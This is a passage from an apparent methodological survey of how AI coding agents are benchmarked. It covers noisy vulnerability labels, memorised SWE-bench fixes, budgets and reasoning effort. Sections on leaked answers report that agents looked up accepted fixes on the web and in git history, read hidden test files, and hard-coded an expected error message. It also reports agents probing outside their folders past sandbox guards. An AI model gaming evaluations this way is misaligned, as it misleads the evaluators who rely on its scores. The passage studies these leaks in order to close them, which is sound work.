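Given only the function, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, close to chance. With the context and a new scoring method, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. On a balanced set, 67% accuracy means that it flagged vulnerable functions 34 percentage points more often than repaired ones, so it could tell many of them apart. Its paired accuracy was 37%, above the 25% that guessing can achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underestimated language models by leaving out context.

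Context may not account for the whole improvement. Li and colleagues selected the code already knowing the repair, so it is oracle context. They also named the type of weakness in the prompt and marked the suspicious statements with the comment `//potential`.

The new scoring method also matters. GPT-4o judged the models' explanations, and a model got credit for flagging a vulnerable function only if its explanation identified the real flaw. Flagging a repaired function counted against the model only if it cited the flaw that the repair had removed. If it cited a different problem, Li and colleagues told it to ignore that problem and look again, up to four times.

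This scoring is sensible, but it can raise accuracy even when the model gets no new context. Suppose a model judged the real flaws as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, but also made unrelated complaints about a random half of the functions. Under ordinary yes-or-no scoring, those complaints would halve the 34-point difference, and the model's accuracy would be 58.5% instead of 67%.

Even with this help, the best models found only about half of the vulnerabilities. Missing context is unlikely to explain most of the misses. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

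### Re-labelling with more evidence

The most direct remedy is to relabel the items with access to the full repository. Annotators should work without seeing the old labels or any system's answers, since either could influence them. Risse and colleagues' review was not blind to the old labels, because every function in their main sample was labeled "vulnerable". The review also took more than 150 hours for 300 functions.

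In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an agent to do this on a much larger scale. They gave Claude Opus 5.0, running in Claude Code, all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent tried to rebuild the code from before and after the repair and find an input that triggered the flaw. It could reject a label only if it found no such input, showed that the disputed code had run, and explained from the source why the function was not at fault.

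One repair to the compression library Zstandard changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In three of them, the repair only added logging. The agent confirmed the label on the fourth function by making it write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and rejected the other three labels.

Overall, Zhang and Chen confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided, and the agent could not test the last 1.5%. When they rescored five existing detectors with the corrected datasets, F1 fell by 4 to 27 points for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul. The corrected datasets also leave out undecided functions and duplicates, which may account for some of the drop.

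Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided, and their judgements supported 545 of them. But they worked from the inputs and logs the agent had collected, so they were better able to catch faulty reasoning than to find evidence the agent had missed.

The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of the 92 BigVul functions that both had decided. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent called the function vulnerable and they called it secure. The two studies also define the label differently, which better evidence can't resolve. Zhang and Chen count any security-relevant defect caused by the function, while Risse and colleagues count only the vulnerability that the commit repaired.

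The correction is also one-sided, because Zhang and Chen audited only functions labelled vulnerable. If a detector correctly flags a vulnerable function that was mislabelled as safe, the result usually still counts as a false alarm. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that re-labelling can also introduce mistakes.

### Recording the evidence for each label

A dataset can also record the code that each label depends on. Evaluators can then check whether the plain model's prompt contained that code, and report one score for the items where it did and another for the items where it did not.

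Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VulContextBench*, annotated 111 commits that introduced vulnerabilities, which they kept after auditing 307 candidates. For each commit, they marked the lines that introduce the flaw, the place where it does harm, the path from an attacker's input, and any definitions that the changed code depends on. To test the annotations, they asked GPT-5.5 what vulnerability each commit introduced. It answered correctly in 27.0% of attempts with the diff alone and 75.1% with the marked code added. The marked code clearly helps, but the test can't show whether the remaining failures came from missing evidence or from GPT-5.5 misreading what it had. GPT-5.5 had also helped to draft the annotations, so a different model would have been a more independent check.

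Code other than the recorded lines can also support a label, so an evaluator should not mark a system wrong just because it cites different lines. Sun and colleagues had three models extract the evidence for the same 93 vulnerabilities. Each pair of models gave consistent explanations for about 94% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, but their lists of key statements matched less closely, with an F1 of 68% to 74%.

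### Items that a system cannot decide

If the supplied context does not contain the answer, the best response is "cannot tell". Risse and colleagues consider letting detectors abstain in such cases, but by their standard a detector that sees only a function could then detect almost no vulnerabilities. Full credit for abstaining would also reward a system that never answers. Reporting how many items each system answered and how accurate those answers were is more informative. Before running any system, the evaluator should determine which items cannot be decided from the context available under each kind of access.

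### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

Reviewers often check only the items on which a system disagrees with the label, because there are fewer of them. This can make the score less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no items, 20 of which have the wrong label:

| | System agrees with the label | System disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 72 | 8 |
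| Label is wrong | 12 | 8 |

The system's measured accuracy is 84%, but it is right about 80 of the 100 items. A reviewer who checks only the 16 disagreements corrects 8 labels, all in the system's favour, which raises its score to 92%. The 12 items on which the system and the label are both wrong still count as correct. Letting models supply missing labels, as they did for most of the reference comments in AACR-Bench, can cause a similar bias.

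Medical researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this procedure discrepancy analysis. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows a better practice. It investigates the discrepancies and reports the findings without recalculating the test's scores.

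Evaluators can reduce the bias by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, they might check 21 of the 84 agreements and find 3 wrong labels, for an estimate of 12 among all 84. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 3 to 30.

Comparing two systems takes less work because the evaluator can re-label only the items on which they give different answers, without telling the annotator which system gave which answer. If the systems give the same answer to an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item does not affect the difference between their scores. In the earlier example of the snippet follower and the perfect reader, the items to re-label are exactly the 20 with wrong labels. Re-labeling them corrects the difference between the two systems' scores but not the individual scores.

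## Remembered and leaked answers

A system can match a correct label without working out the answer from the code the evaluator meant it to use. A model may have learned about a public project in training, which can raise the score of a plain model that receives no code. An agent may also find the answer during the run, in later commits, on the web or in files the evaluator left accessible. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) separates these two problems, because a leak during the run can help a model that remembers nothing. They also affect comparisons differently, because both systems can use what the model remembers but only the agent can search for a leak.

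### The no-context baseline

A no-context baseline is a run in which the prompt identifies the item but includes none of its code. For the `isEmpty` commit, the prompt would contain the guidelines, the question and the commit identifier. For a bug, the prompt usually contains the project's name and the issue text. The model has to answer from its training, from hints in the wording or by guessing.

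The baseline shows how much of a score a model can get without any code. If the baseline is well above chance, as in Härtel's study, where Sonnet classified 82% of repositories from their names, supplying code can't raise the score as much.

A correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it. Suppose an issue reports that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break, and the model replies that the fix belongs in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The model may be reproducing the fix from its training data. It may only have learned that Django keeps its username rules in that file, or it may have guessed the path from Django's naming habits. Familiarity with a project is useful, and an experienced contributor would have it too, but recall of the fix makes the test meaningless. Neither familiarity with Django nor recall of its fixes would help much on a company's private code.

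A model with a low score may still have memorised some of the fixes. It may fail to recall a fix from the issue text alone but recognise the faulty function when the code is in its input. The baseline is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what the model has memorised.

### Predicting which files a fix will change

Fattha and colleagues built their study around such a baseline. Its 105 issues come from Ansible (an automation tool), Open Library (a web application) and qutebrowser (a web browser). The reference labels are the files that the real fix changed, excluding tests, changelogs and similar material. The F1 score pools hits and errors across all issues, so an issue with many files counts for more.

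These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with each row adding to the one above:

| System | What changed | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Starting point, issue text only | 0.199 | 0.152 to 0.253 |
| Agent with a Python tool | Access, prompt, runner and number of calls | 0.598 | 0.538 to 0.657 |
| Python tool in a fuller harness | Prompt, format of tool calls, limits on turns and time | 0.677 | 0.628 to 0.724 |
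| Repository tools added | Tools for reading, searching and listing files | 0.695 | 0.649 to 0.742 |
| Map of specialists added | A short description of agents that each cover some folders | 0.684 | 0.634 to 0.734 |
| Specialists available | Permission to consult those agents | 0.664 | 0.614 to 0.715 |

The first step accounts for most of the gain, but it changes four things at once, as the table shows. The agent had the location of the repository and a running Python session, in which it could write code to list, search and open files. Its prompt therefore had to explain how to act and how to submit an answer. A separate program, the runner, executed the code, returned the output, and rejected any answer given before the model had seen some output. The agent also took a median of 24 turns instead of one. It did better than the plain model on 91 issues and worse on 9, so the four changes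 together clearly helped.

The results for BM25, the word-matching search, suggest that access to the repository helps a good deal on its own. BM25 uses no language model and no loop, but it searched an index of the repository and beat plain Haiku in all five groups of issues. Its F1 ranged from 0.310 to 0.500, compared with 0.097 to 0.322 for Haiku.

Invented file names support the same conclusion. Nonexistent source files made up 36% of plain Haiku's predictions and 20% of plain Sonnet 4.6's, but only 3% for the Haiku agent with the Python tool and 1% once it had the repository tools. Some of these paths may exist in another version of the project. In Open Library, the plain models often got the layout slightly wrong, writing `catalog/` instead of `openlibrary/catalog/`. A partial or outdated memory can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

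The later steps mattered less. Moving the Python tool to the fuller harness raised F1 by 0.079. Adding the repository tools made no significant difference, because without them the model wrote Python code that did the same things. The specialists lowered F1 by 0.031 in total, but the average difference per issue was not significant. Telling the main agent to consult them every time, or giving it Agentless's list of files to start from, changed F1 by about 0.01 in single runs.

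Fattha and colleagues also ran four published methods with Haiku. Three scored between 0.375 and 0.395. The best, LocAgent, scored 0.540, or 0.586 when only the first few files it listed counted. These methods are at a disadvantage because they can only name Python files, but LocAgent also scored lower than the agent with repository tools on Python files alone (0.647 versus 0.719). Stronger models did better, and Codex with GPT-6.1-Terra did best, at 0.751.

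No system was good at predicting files that did not exist yet. The best found 3 of the 10 new source files and about 2% of the 175 other new files, mostly tests and changelog entries. Ansible's documentation was also hard to predict because the issues did not mention it. The agent with repository tools found 71% of the code files in the 2020 Ansible issues but only 29% of the documentation files.

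#### Whether Haiku remembered the fixes

Haiku's training data ends in July 2025, and 19 of the Ansible issues date from January to May 2026. Plain Haiku's F1 on these 19 was 0.322, compared with 0.257 on the Ansible issues from 2020 and about 0.10 on Open Library and qutebrowser. It should have done worse on the newer issues if it had relied mainly on remembered fixes, so its score seems to reflect familiarity with Ansible, which is widely used, more than recall of particular fixes.

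The evidence is weak, though, because the 0.322 figure varied a lot between runs, the newer fixes changed fewer files, and a coding agent wrote the newer issue texts. Fattha and colleagues say their data can't separate familiarity from memorised fixes.

The same 19 issues are better evidence about the agent's lead because Haiku can't have learned their fixes in training. The agent with the Python tool scored 0.747 on them, 0.425 above the plain model, and remembered fixes do not explain that lead.

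### Recall of SWE-bench

The issues in SWE-bench are older and much better known. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked for one file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best. The right-hand column leaves out issues whose text contained file paths or import statements:

| Issues | o3, all issues | o3, no paths in the text |
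|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |
| C# projects | 30% | 18% |

The third row is the most informative because it compares issues from the same projects. If o3 were only familiar with the projects, it should have done about as well on their newer issues, but it scored 20 points lower where the text gave no paths. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to recall of particular issues. Recall probably explains part of it, but the projects have also changed over time, and a model may know their older layout better. The lower scores on other projects are harder to interpret because those projects may be larger or less predictably organised.

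Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, added a second condition, in which the model also saw a list of the repository's files but not their contents. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right files:

| Issues | At least one file, text only | At least one file, with list | Every file, text only | Every file, with list |
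|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the model had probably seen the SWE-bench tasks in training, since otherwise it should not be able to solve the task with so little context. But when given the file list, it found at least one correct file for 87.2% of the January 2025 issues, slightly more often than on SWE-bench Verified, so file names are evidently often enough to identify a correct file. On that measure, the model's main advantage on SWE-bench Verified was that it already knew the file names, which shows familiarity with the projects but not necessarily recall of the fixes.

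The gap remains large when the model has to name every file that a fix changes. That may be partly because, by Fattha and colleagues' count, only 14% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file. If fixes in the other benchmarks change more files, naming all of them is harder even for a model with no memory of any of the benchmarks.

Models can recall much less about newer, less familiar projects. *GraphScent* (2026) let models name up to five files for each issue and counted only issues that did not mention a correct file. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, named a correct file for 38.7% of the issues from well-known repositories but only 11.1% of 63 issues from 2025 and 2026.

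#### Models that reproduce the fix

Reproducing a fix is much stronger evidence that a model remembers the answer than naming a file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit what other models remembered about each task. GPT-5 had the real fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Given a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote the exact condition that the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the lines that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of a fix when given only the task's identifier.

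A model could not give any of these answers just from knowing how a project is organised. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, but did not say for how many tasks the models could give such answers.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models remember answers. They revealed each issue to the models piece by piece, without any code, while human experts checked the responses for details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model recalled part of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. There was some evidence of a leak for more than 65%, but that figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which familiarity with the repository could explain.

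In a more mechanical test, Liang and colleagues showed models the lines before each change. The share of tasks in which a model wrote at least one changed block exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. The team did not run this test on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how many of the blocks were short enough to guess.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its models recalled less of it. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, often because the tests demand details that the issue does not mention. Fattha and colleagues took 67 of their 105 issues from SWE-bench Pro. They scored lists of files and ran no tests, so faulty tests don't affect their results, but misleading issue texts could.

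### Why using the same model does not cancel memory

Even when the plain model and the agent use the same language model, memory cancels out of the comparison only if it adds the same number of points to both scores.

Suppose that, without memory, a plain model would solve 20% of the tasks and an agent 60%. Now suppose that the model remembers the fixes for 30% of the tasks, and that both systems always use what it remembers. On the other 70% they perform as before:

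plain model: 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44

agent: 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72

The agent's lead shrinks from 40 points to 28, because the agent would have solved many of the remembered tasks anyway. But if the model recalls a fix only after seeing the surrounding code, the plain model stays at 20% and the agent's lead grows to 52 points.

Chen and colleagues showed that agents, too, benefit from familiar code. They disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified and kept the bugs and the behaviour of the programs the same. Files, classes and functions got new names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the definitions in the relevant files and rewrote some of the code near the bug. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent:

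| Model | Original | Only names changed | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the issues had almost no effect by itself. Most of the extra work went into exploration. On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and still wrote the same fix.

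The disguise might simply make the code harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a less descriptive name for database code than `QuerySet`. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories of 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 issues (17.27%) both before and after. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five issues, so chance could have hidden it. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence against this explanation, since it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer issues.

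Familiar names therefore seem to save agents a lot of searching. Chen and colleagues did not test plain models, so it is unknown whether the disguise would hurt a plain model with the same files in its prompt more or less than it hurts an agent.

### Later commits in the repository

Most benchmarks of this kind use bugs that programmers have already fixed. The evaluator resets the repository to the commit before the fix, which restores the old files. But the `.git` folder may still contain every later commit, including the fix. `git log --all` lists these commits, and `git show` opens any of them.

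*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that did this in bluemonday, a library for cleaning up HTML. The bug description contained a hint that the flaw had appeared before. The agent searched the history once, for issue number 56, and opened the original fix before editing any code.

The problem became public in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites a 2025 report about SWE-bench and reports from 2025 and 2026 about SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench team removed the later commits from its environment images, the ready-made copies agents work in, and cleaned the images up further in early 2026. Evaluators who had already downloaded the old images still had the leak.

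Some early fixes for leaked answers were incomplete. In June 2026, *Claw-SWE-Bench* reported that the code for building SWE-bench Multilingual's images had removed later commits only from Python projects. For other languages, it deleted the link to the online repository but left the local history in place. Agents could take a pull request number from the task description and look up the fix there.

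After a full cleanup, none of the eight models scored higher than before on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Qwen's loss is six tasks and could be chance, but Opus's is 24 tasks.

### The web and the evaluator's files

Deleting the history does not help much if the agent can go online. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company cleaned its local repositories, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. One tried to download Django's 1,000 most recent commits and search them for a term from the issue. Blocking GitHub's address was harder than Poolside had expected. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks the company used were open to leaks through history or web search.

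The most detailed measurements are in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published in 2026 by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Reward hacking here means getting a high score in a way the evaluator did not intend. A model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the local history.

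Jain then deleted the history and blocked the network, except for sites that distribute software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | History and web open | Both restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
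| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

With everything open, Composer 2.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. With the restrictions, it was behind both.

An agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write it anyway. By Jain's count, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it presumably solved most of those tasks without the fix. Even the 14 points may overstate the effect of the leaks, because the restrictions also blocked ordinary documentation. But some leaks may have remained, because a package site may offer a later release of the same project that includes the fix.

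The 14 points are the relevant figure for a comparison with a plain model, because the leak would add them only to the agent's score.

Agents can also find material meant for scoring. One agent in Jain's review found a web page with the hidden tests and the real fix. Another obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. Installed software can also reveal that a bug has been fixed. In a task about the program jq, the installed version already included the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

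### Closing the leaks without removing the evidence

The simplest way to keep agents from seeing later commits is to delete the history and create a new repository with a single commit. The study that reported the bluemonday case does this by default and warns that blocking only the web or only the history is not enough. Fattha and colleagues also replaced the history before every issue. They added a guard that blocked network connections, Git commands and access to files outside the agent's folder, and they logged what the agents did.

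The guard stopped 159 actions in 141 of the 2,205 agent runs. Of these, 69 were Git commands, some of which searched the whole history for a term from the issue. Another 64 used a temporary folder shared with other programs, and 8 involved web addresses or network programs. These attempts show that the controls were necessary, but not that the agents meant to cheat, since programmers normally look through a project's history.

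Fattha and colleagues then searched the logs for the identifier of each real fix and for any longer line that the fix had added. The only gap they found was that an early version of the guard allowed access to the shared temporary folder. The agent searched that folder in 44 runs, usually because it had guessed that the repository was there. In four of those runs, the output included files from the researchers' own analysis, which contained the correct answers. The researchers repeated these four runs in November 2026 under a stricter guard. Leaving out the affected runs changed the pooled F1 by less than 0.001.

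The audit could not show which files a program opened after an agent had started it. Codex ran in a sandbox that blocked the network but let it read files outside its folder, so the logs were the only check on whether it had done so.

Some tasks depend on the repository's history, so deleting it is not always appropriate. In the `isEmpty` example, the agent's first command was `git show`, and without the earlier commit it would have had nothing to compare. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans `git log` and `git show`, and where it can't disable them, it counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This is safe for bug fixing, but it also penalizes an agent that only looked at earlier commits. *SWE-Time* (2026) instead keeps the real history up to a cutoff date for each task, so an agent can investigate when a bug appeared but can't see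 the later fix.

Evaluators who check logs afterwards must make the same distinction. According to *FrogNano* (2026), a commit belongs to the past if it appears in `git log` without the option that shows all branches. A commit is a leak if it is later than the starting point, mentions the same issue and changes the same files as the real fix. Code that matches the fix is not a leak if it was already in the project, since fixes often move or copy existing code.

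None of these controls affects what a model remembers. In Fattha and colleagues' logs, lines from the real fixes appeared 43 times, and 41 of those were in text the model had written itself. The model may have worked out those lines from the code or remembered them from training, and a record of what the agent opened can't show which.

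## Budgets, failed runs and what a report should state

Even when nothing leaks, the agent usually has a far larger budget than the plain model. When Fattha and colleagues asked models which files a fix would change, the plain model used about 1,000 tokens per issue, and the agents in the fuller harness used between 650,000 and 1.12 million. To measure how much of an agent's lead comes from its larger budget, an evaluator has to choose a unit for comparing the two budgets, and the result can depend on the unit. The scores also depend on how the evaluator counts runs that ended without an answer, and a small difference in scores may be due to chance.

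### Tokens, money, time and attempts

| Unit | What it captures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The amount of text the model processes | It counts resent history the same as new text |
| Money | What the user pays | It changes with prices and cache discounts |
| Time | How long the user waits | It depends on the provider's speed, and repeated calls can run in parallel |
| Calls or attempts | The number of chances to get the answer | One call may be a short search and another may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning |

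Tokens exaggerate an agent's budget because each call resends the earlier history. If the first prompt has A tokens and each step adds d more, then n calls send

total input = n × A + d × n(n − 1)/2

If an agent's first prompt is 1,500 tokens and each step adds 1,000, ten calls send 60,000 tokens in total and twenty send 220,000. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, measured this on a programming problem, where an agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally.

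Most of the resent text is cheap, but the discount depends on the provider. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) priced one large set of agent runs at $3,114 with all input at the list price and $1,394 with cached input at the cache rate. Gemini's cached tokens cost about 25% of the normal rate in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), whereas Claude Fable 5.2's cost 2.5%.

A small test published by CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, shows how the units can disagree. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix nine bugs in Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. One agent could only search an index of the code, another had a local copy, and a third had both. The last two columns apply Claude Fable 5.2's prices to the average token counts, first with its real cache rate and then with cached tokens at a quarter of the normal price:

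| Agent's access | Calls | New input | Output | Resent input | Time | Cost, real cache rate | Cost, quarter-price cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 4 | 44,000 | 2,000 | 141,000 | 1 min 16 s | $0.46 | $0.71 |
| Local copy only | 6 | 23,000 | 4,000 | 162,000 | 2 min 24 s | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| Both | 8 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 234,000 | 2 min 25 s | $0.38 | $0.80 |

The CNCF post describes the agent with both kinds of access as the most expensive, and that agent does use the most tokens and make the most calls. At Fable 5.2's real prices, however, the index-only agent costs the most because it reads the most new text. With the smaller cache discount, the agent with both kinds of access is again the most expensive.

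Prices also differ between models. In *REAgent* (2026), an existing agent called Trae-agent used 3.67 million input tokens per solved issue with one model and 3.19 million with another, but the costs were $1.05 and $0.38.

Counting the user's waiting time can also change the comparison. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested a policy that starts at a model's lowest reasoning effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this cost 4.8% less in provider charges than always using the highest effort. The saving rose to 19.5% when they also counted the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. The higher figure assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, which is often untrue.

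### How a plain model can use a larger budget

The simplest use of extra money is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and each call is independent. A majority of five calls is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right 83%. But if each call is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 21 is right 17% of the time. Voting can therefore lower the score on items whose supplied context points to the wrong answer, so the evaluator should also report the single-call score.

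For tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a patch, votes rarely agree, so the plain model needs a selector, which could be a set of example tests or another model that compares the candidates. The selector must use only information that would be available in practice. If the evaluator counts an item as solved whenever any candidate is correct, the evaluator is using the answer key to select, and the score shows what a perfect selector could achieve.

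An evaluator can also use the plain model's budget for a single call with more reasoning or more code in the prompt. These options may work better than voting when the prompt lacks a needed file or the task requires a long chain of inferences. The evaluator can choose among them using separate practice items, then fix the choice before the test.

### Experiments with equal budgets

Dong and Shigida compared repeated single calls to a language model with an agent on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agent, SWE-agent, could write, run and debug its programs in a terminal. They tested it in a single run and with the budget split among three independent runs. Each method could spend up to $2 per problem or, in a separate comparison, make up to 50 calls. Repeated single calls solved more problems than either form of the agent at every budget, in dollars or calls.

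The rule for choosing a solution strongly favoured the single calls. Codeforces judged every sample, and a problem counted as solved if it accepted any of them. A single agent run ended with one solution, so the plain model had many more chances to be accepted. This rule is reasonable if the user has a perfect automatic checker and wrong attempts carry no penalty. It would be meaningless for classifying commits, because 50 random guesses among three permitted answers would almost certainly include the right one.

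Dong and Shigida also derive a measure for comparing methods that can be retried until one attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

For example, suppose a single call succeeds 30% of the time and costs 2 cents, while an agent run succeeds 60% of the time and costs 9 cents. The values are 17.8 for the call and 10.2 for the agent. Four calls cost 8 cents and have a 76% chance of at least one success, so they are a better purchase than one agent run.

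The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average over many tasks can mislead. A model with a 30% average might solve 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case a hundred calls still solve only 30%. Tasks that need a file missing from the prompt are often among those the model never solves. Dong and Shigida accept that agents have clear advantages in software engineering, where finding and editing files is unavoidable.

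*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model call with systems in which several copies of a model divide the work, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. The test used general-knowledge questions that require several linked facts. The single call was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At that budget, single calls averaged 29.0% accuracy and a chain of copies averaged 36.4%. At 500 tokens, the averages were 39.0% and 37.6%.

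They give a theoretical reason to expect this. The messages the copies pass to each other are computed from the original context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that opens files, because each new file can add information.

Their experiment also shows that systems given the same limit may not use the same amount. The visible reasoning in Gemini 2.5's single calls levelled off well below the requested budget, while the systems that made several calls produced more visible reasoning under the same limit. Evaluators should therefore report both the limit and how much each system used.

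The simpler method does not always win when budgets are equal. In *AgentPSO* (2026), several copies of a model improved their own instructions on practice problems before a mathematics test. The baseline used the same total number of calls to take a majority vote among 11 samples per question, but the multi-agent method still scored highest, at 79.5%. The multi-agent method made 1,400 of its 2,200 calls before the test, or seven for each of the 200 test questions. On a test with 2,000 questions, the same preparation would have added 0.7 calls per question. A report should therefore state the budget used for preparation separately, along with the number of test items that share it.

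Sometimes a report should not compare agents with single model calls. In *FinHardBench* (2026), two coding agents each completed three hardware-design tasks, including one on which only 2 of 18 single calls had succeeded. The paper notes that the agents used stronger models and made more calls. Claude Code made eight calls on that task. If each call had a 2-in-18 chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed 61% of the time. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the agents' success.

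The results of these equal-budget experiments are good reasons to include a repeated-call baseline, but none of the experiments involved a repository, so they don't show that the baseline would match an agent on repository work. The agents in Fattha and colleagues' fuller harness used at least 650 times as many tokens as the plain model. Matching their token use would take hundreds of calls, and more calls with only the issue text would not reveal which files exist.

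### Reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that changes how much they write before answering and, in an agent, how long they work. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application repeatedly from one detailed specification. A human evaluator checked 14 requirements, and a run was perfect if all of them worked without correction.

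The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Raising the effort from "high" to "xHigh" increased the share of perfect runs from 28% (5 of 18) to 89% (16 of 18). The number of corrections needed fell from 16 to 3. The 18 runs at each level came from three conditions, and Mehta later added a fourth:

| Condition | Perfect at high effort | Perfect at xHigh effort | Rise in median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
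| Basic | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 9% |
| With a browser testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 29% |
| With a long prompt about visual design | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 21% |
| With a short prompt about visual design | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 14% |

Mehta ran the last condition several weeks later as a separate experiment and left it out of the headline figures. Including it changes the results to 6 of 24 (25%) and 17 of 24 (71%). The gain is still large, but it evidently depends on what else is in the prompt.

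The study tested one application, and one person judged whether it worked. All the systems were agents that could read files and run commands, so "tool access" in the title refers only to the browser tool. The result shows that running an agent at a higher effort setting than the plain model would confound the comparison, but it does not show that extra reasoning could replace access to a repository.

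The browser tool raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xHigh without clearly improving the results. Most of the added tokens came from earlier history being sent again. At high effort, a run read 2.3 million cached tokens in the basic condition and 5.3 million with the tool, but it wrote slightly less new text with the tool.

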